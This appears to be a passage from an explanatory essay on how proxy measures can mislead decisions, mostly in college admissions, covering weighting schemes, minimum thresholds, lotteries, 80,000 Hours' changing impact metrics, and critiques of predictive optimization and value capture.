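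Reinforcement learning has no close equivalent in admissions either, because a college can't change its applicants. Best-of-n is more similar, since a college that admits 5 percent of applicants is roughly keeping the best of 20, though that is far fewer than the thousands of answers in the experiments. The values of α and β describe particular language models, so a college can't use them to find its own turning point, or to learn whether it has one. But a college that fits its rule to past students can make the same kind of mistake with an applicant who is unlike any of them.

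A college can use its own records to look for the point where selecting for higher predicted grades stops helping. It has no outcomes for the applicants it rejected, but it has them for the highest scorers who enrolled. It can group past students by predicted grade and check whether the top group did better than the next one down. The comparison needs an outcome closer to the college's goal than grades are, and it may mislead if many of the highest scorers chose to go elsewhere.

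## What can be done when no single measure is good enough?

If a college finds that its highest scorers do no better than the group below them, it can choose its measures more carefully, combine several, or use a score only to rule out applicants who probably couldn't cope. It can also leave part of the choice to chance. With each remedy, someone still has to decide what matters, and some critics think a predicted outcome shouldn't determine who is admitted.

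### Choosing what to measure

Decision analysts help people choose between options that differ in several ways. They use the term "attribute" for a measure of something the decision-maker cares about. Ralph Keeney and Robin Gregory distinguish three types of attribute in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005).

| Type | What it is | Example for a college |
|---|---|---|
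| Natural | A familiar measure of the goal itself | Debt in dollars, if the goal is low debt |
| Constructed | A scale made for the decision, with a description of each level | Independence in research, from "follows instructions" to "designs own studies" |
| Proxy | A measure of something else that is linked to the goal | First-year grades, if the goal is learning |

The same figure can be a different type of attribute for different goals. Salary is close to a natural attribute if the goal is to repay a loan, but it is a proxy if the goal is a worthwhile career.

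Keeney and Gregory want an attribute to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. "Good" and "fair" are ambiguous because two readers may picture different results. A test on which half the class gets full marks isn't comprehensive, because it doesn't distinguish between those students. A direct attribute describes what people care about, so no proxy is direct. An attribute is operational if someone can get the figures and use them to compare options, and understandable if the people deciding know what a given level means.

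These requirements often conflict. Asking graduates at 30 whether their careers are worthwhile is more direct than recording first-year grades, but the college has to wait twelve years and then find the graduates. A constructed scale can be both direct and quick, but raters may score the same student differently.

### Why people give proxies too much weight

People may misjudge how much weight to give even a reasonable proxy. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987), in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, asked people to weigh the cost of controlling pollution against its results. One set of questions described the results as numbers of pollution-related illnesses, and the other as levels of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. If people cared about emissions only because of illness, their answers to the first set implied how much weight emissions should get in the second.

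Almost all participants gave emissions too much weight, and in a simulated policy decision they made substantially worse choices by their own standards as a result. Their answers were best explained by their relying on a general feeling about how important health was compared with money, instead of working out how much money a particular cut in emissions was worth. Some participants may also have disliked pollution for other reasons, which would look like the same mistake.

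Suppose an official would pay $50 million to prevent 100 illnesses, or $500,000 for each. A filter would cut emissions from the highest level to the lowest but prevent only 40 illnesses, because most of the illnesses have other causes. At $500,000 each, she should pay at most $20 million for the filter. If she considers only that health matters a great deal, and not how many illnesses the filter would prevent, she may offer $50 million again.

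A college makes the same mistake if it gives grades a high weight because learning is important, without checking how much more learning goes with a higher grade. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a way to avoid this. The decision-maker predicts each goal from the available attributes, then says how much she values the goals. She no longer has to make a hard inference in her head, but she needs evidence of how the attributes relate to the goals.

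### Weighting two measures

Here are three invented programmes. For each, a college knows the graduates' median pay and the share who call their careers worthwhile. It scores the lowest figure in each column 0 and the highest 100, and scales the rest in proportion.

| Programme | Median pay | Careers worthwhile | Pay score | Worthwhile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70,000 | 50% | 100 | 0 |
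| B | $60,000 | 74% | 60 | 80 |
| C | $45,000 | 80% | 0 | 100 |

The college then calculates

total = w × pay score + (1 − w) × worthwhile score,

where w is the weight on pay.

| Weight on pay | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 76 | 80 | C |
| 50% | 50 | 70 | 50 | B |
| 80% | 80 | 64 | 20 | A |

Any of the three programmes can come first on the same data, depending on the weights, so choosing the weights is a value judgement. With equal weights, an extra percentage point of graduates with worthwhile careers counts as much as an extra $833 in median pay. With a weight of 20 percent on pay, it counts as much as $3,333, and with 80 percent, only $208. Giving the measures equal weight, as Dawes suggested, is also a choice about how much pay should count against worthwhile careers.

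A committee may not have to agree on the exact weights. B ranks first whenever the weight on pay is between 25 and 67 percent, so a member who favours 30 percent and another who favours 60 percent can both choose B.

The effect of a weight can also change without anyone noticing. Suppose pay has a weight of 70 percent, and A beats B by 70 points to 66. Then somebody adds programme D, where graduates earn $20,000 and 60 percent call their careers worthwhile. D comes last by a long way, but pay now ranges from $20,000 to $70,000, so each extra $1,000 counts half as much as before. B's pay score and total both rise to 80, and B overtakes A.

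To avoid this, the college can ask people how much pay they would give up for ten more satisfied graduates in every hundred. But the answer may depend on how the question is asked. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) call it disturbing that people express different preferences in different tasks. They taught people someone else's values and compared three ways of expressing them, including choosing between options and rating each one.

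A weighted total depends on further assumptions. *Problem Structuring for Multicriteria Decision Analysis Interventions* (Franco and Montibeller, 2010) warns against measuring the same concern twice. If a college gives equal weights to essays, average marks and class rank, school marks get two-thirds of the weight. Adding scores also requires that people can judge an option on one measure without knowing how it does on the others. They can't do this if an applicant's excellent mathematics is of little use unless she can follow lectures in English.

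On the straight-line scale used here, a rise in pay from $45,000 to $55,000 also counts as much as one from $60,000 to $70,000. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2021) introduces such assumptions about strength of preference. Its two authors believe many decision analysts don't appreciate them.

### Using a measure as a floor

A floor is a minimum that every option has to reach. The college might require that at least 70 percent of graduates find their careers worthwhile, and then choose the qualifying programme whose graduates earn the most. This rules out A, and the college would choose B. If the college raised the floor to 76 percent, only C would qualify, so setting the floor is also a value judgement.

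In the 1950s the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough. Someone who sells a house this way sets a price and accepts the first offer that meets it. If no offer does, the seller lowers the price. Simon argued that people choose this way mainly because they lack the time and information to find the best option.

A faulty proxy is another reason to stop at good enough, because much of the damage from maximising a proxy appears when its value is very high. The recommendation website in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would have ended with a goal value of 20 instead of 14.14 if its machine had stopped at a proxy score of 10, but the designer would have needed to know to stop there.

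A minimum score works best when the measure predicts failure better than it predicts exceptional success. The wartime pilot tests, for example, predicted who would fail training much better than who would do well in combat. A sensible policy would have been to reject the lowest scorers without using high scores to assign the most important missions.

A floor removes the reward for pushing a measure higher once it is met, but it strongly rewards gaining the last few points needed to reach it. Suppose a school gets a bonus for each pupil who scores at least 50. It gains most by helping a pupil on 48, and nothing by helping one on 20 or 80. The US earnings test is also a floor, so a programme just below it has a strong reason to change which students it accepts. A floor does less harm when few people are close to it, when they can't easily cross it without real improvement, and when doing better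 than the minimum adds little to the goal.

### Drawing lots

If 1,000 applicants meet the minimum standard for 200 places, the college still has to choose among them. Many of the differences used to rank them may mean little, as the unstable rankings in Lee and colleagues' study showed. The college could openly acknowledge this uncertainty by holding a lottery among qualified applicants. A lottery would also give applicants less reason to spend months slightly improving a score that already qualifies.

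A lottery also protects against enormous errors. In the example of ten scholarships and 10,000 applicants, a clerk's mistakes put ten random people at the top of the list. All ten would win if the committee took the top ten, but on average only one would win if it drew the winners at random from the top 100.

| Method | Average goal with correct scores | Average goal with ten wrong scores |
|---|---|---|
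| Top ten | 3.37 | 0 |
| Ten at random from the top 100 | 2.67 | 2.43 |

The lottery does 0.70 worse if the scores are right and 2.43 better if they are wrong. On average, it is the better method if the chance that the scores are wrong is above about 22 percent. It would be a poor method for scores that someone has carefully checked.

For decades the Netherlands filled many medical school places with a lottery that gave applicants with better school marks better odds, which let economists compare similar winners and losers. In *The Returns to Medical School* (2016), Ketel, Leuven and colleagues found that doctors earned at least 20 percent more than they would have in their next-best occupation, in every year after graduation that the study covered.

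A lottery discards useful information. If a score correlates .5 with the goal, students drawn at random from the top 20 percent of applicants average 0.70 standard deviations above the applicant mean on the goal, compared with 1.03 for the top 5 percent. The best applicant may lose to someone who barely qualified, which many people find unfair. The Dutch weighting reduced this problem but restored some of the reward for higher marks. The college also needs a proxy to decide who enters the lottery, so anyone the proxy wrongly excludes has no chance of admission.

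### How 80,000 Hours revised its measure

An organisation can also keep revising its measure as it finds faults. The career charity 80,000 Hours wants people to do more good over their whole careers. It can't wait decades for the results or see what people would have done without its advice, so for years it counted "significant plan changes" instead.

80,000 Hours at first counted a significant plan change when someone became at least 20 percent more or less confident in a career path, cause or next step because of the charity. *New definition of a significant plan change* dropped this test because such a shift is hard to measure. The new definition counted people who told the charity that it had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Staff tracked the number of changes monthly and, every year or two, separately estimated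 how much an average change was worth.

When 80,000 Hours counted significant plan changes, deciding to enter politics instead of academia counted as one change, and so did keeping the same career plan but giving away an extra 10 percent of income. The charity therefore also weighted each change by its estimated importance. These figures are from its *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016), with the average weight added.

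| Year | New plan changes | Weighted total | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 26 | 125 | 4.8 |
| 2014 | 74 | 148.7 | 2.0 |
| 2015 | 353 | 326.9 | 0.9 |

In 2015 the number of changes grew by 377 percent but the weighted total grew by only 120 percent, so many of the additional changes must have been small. 80,000 Hours explained that a typical change with a weight of 0.1 was a move to gain better skills or credentials that was less clearly aimed at an urgent problem.

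The weighted total then caused problems as a target. The charity planned to triple the total in 2017 while concentrating on the most valuable changes. But the scale didn't properly reflect how valuable those changes were, each one took one to three years to bring about, and the charity's planned projects were better at producing small changes. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* recounts that the charity abandoned the target halfway through the year and added ratings of 100 and 1,000 to the scale.

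With the new ratings, the total doubled from about 1,200 points in 2016 to 2,400 in 2017, according to *80,000 Hours annual review released*. Ten people were rated 100 and one was rated 1,000. Those eleven ratings made up 2,000 of the 2,400 points, so a few wrong ratings could change the result substantially.

Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the funder Coefficient Giving, later asked some of the people behind the top changes in the 2018 review, in more detail, what they would have done without the charity. Some gave it much less credit than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated the charity's effect on the recorded changes by a factor of two. Five changes with ratings of 100 or more did not meet the charity's new standard.

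In 2019 the charity spent about a year of one person's working time building two replacements: a detailed investigation of the most important changes and a quicker count of changes that met fixed criteria. It admitted that it didn't know how well the quick count tracked the important cases, and that the new approach still seemed to miss much of its impact. The following year, 80,000 Hours (2020) reported a net 11 of the most important changes and 188 that met the fixed criteria.

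More recently, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported simpler figures such as hours spent with its content, advising calls and job placements. Its newsletter subscribers doubled from about 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. But after a closer analysis in 2025, it cut spending on advertisements because they didn't seem to be attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 reported about 181 newly discovered placements through its job board, but also a rise in weaker candidates.

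In each case the charity learned most when it checked an easy count against something slower and more expensive. Those checks also rely on people's memories and staff judgement, so they reduce the error in the count but don't give a true figure for the good the charity does.

### Should predictions decide at all?

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan criticise using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They examined eight systems that do this, including the COMPAS risk score, and think better measures often can't fix the problems with such decisions. They raised seven objections, some of them familiar from other cases: the recorded outcome may differ from the goal, an accurate prediction may not show how to help, and people may respond strategically.

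They also object that people's lives are hard to predict by any method, and that those affected can't effectively contest the result. If a formula rejects a college applicant because students with similar files got low grades, she can't prove that she would have done better, because the rejection prevents her from trying. If the college had instead rejected her for lacking a required chemistry course, she could take one.

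Wang and colleagues found that their objections applied to all eight systems and that redesign couldn't easily remove them. They conclude that developers should have to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it. Their conclusion is most persuasive when a mistake takes away someone's freedom, and less so when the system decides who gets a reminder about financial aid.

The eight systems have faults, but the alternatives may have just as many. Kleinberg and colleagues' results suggest that New York judges could have used predictions to jail far fewer people with no more missed court appearances, so refusing to use predictions may also do harm. Even the chemistry requirement depends on a belief that students without the course would struggle, but the college can state that belief, applicants can dispute it, and everyone knows how to meet the requirement.

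### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more concerned about how measures change people's values. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. They then come to reason mainly in terms of the simplified version. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring mainly about the number of steps.

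Value capture differs from gaming a measure. A tutor who drills pupils in exam tricks for a bonus may know that drilling isn't teaching. A student whose values have been captured by grades no longer wants anything that grades leave out. Showing her that grades are a poor proxy for learning won't change her mind, because high grades have become her goal.

In the book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores can make games delightful but drain the meaning from work and education. Part of the answer is that players adopt a game's goal only while they play. Salaries and university rankings are much harder to set aside because employers and other people keep using them. Institutions also need figures that strangers can compare, so their measures tend to leave out information that makes sense only in context.

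Nguyen relies mainly on philosophical argument and examples, which don't show how often capture happens. Some of these changes in values may also be improvements, as when a student takes up statistics for the grade and finds that she loves it. Nguyen's complaint is strongest when people let an institution's measure replace their own values without asking whether it suits them.

Adding more measures doesn't remove this danger. A college may make it worse by publishing a single weighted score, because a score that combines ten measures looks more complete than a salary figure alone. Setting a minimum for a measure leaves people more freedom, since they can ignore the measure once they are safely above the minimum.

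### Does unaided judgement avoid these problems?

Defenders of measurement can reply that a committee without a formula still pursues an unstated objective, because its choices about whom to accept and reject favour certain qualities. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, take a similar view of decisions in general, in which a person's set of objectives can capture what is "better" for them.

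Their experiments also show why leaving objectives unstated is risky. When people listed what they wanted from a decision, they left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. The missing ones were almost as important to them as those they had listed. An admissions reader who relies on intuition may forget just as much, and nobody will have a written list to check for omissions.

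People make value judgements when they compare programmes even without a formula, which answers the objection that formulas bring such judgements into a decision. Suppose three readers compare programmes A, B and C, and care about pay to different degrees. Each may sincerely choose a different programme as the best without realising why they disagree. If they write down how much weight they give each measure, they can at least argue about the weights.

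The reply is too strong if it implies that every unaided choice follows a hidden formula. A committee's majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single set of weights can reproduce those preferences. A reader may also notice something important in one applicant's file that nobody thought to list, and change her mind about what the college should value. Dawes's evidence that people combine information badly is a reason to doubt such exceptions, but he could rarely have told from the outcomes he used when an exception was wise.

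Stating an objective can also create problems. Applicants can aim at a published score more easily than at the tastes of twenty admissions readers, which makes gaming and value capture more likely. If every college uses the same formula, an applicant it underrates will be rejected everywhere, whereas different readers may make different mistakes. But when twenty readers each apply their own hidden standard, admission depends partly on who reads the application.

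The reply also doesn't answer Wang and colleagues, who doubt that a prediction about someone's future should decide what happens to them. But it suggests that their doubt should extend beyond machine learning. An interviewer who rejects a candidate because she "wouldn't fit in" is also making a prediction, and the candidate has even less chance of contesting it than a model's.

A college unsure how far to trust its readers could let them fill a few places against the formula's advice. The readers would write down their reasons before any results came in. The college could later interview those students, and some whom the formula ranked just high enough to get in, about parts of their education that grades don't record.
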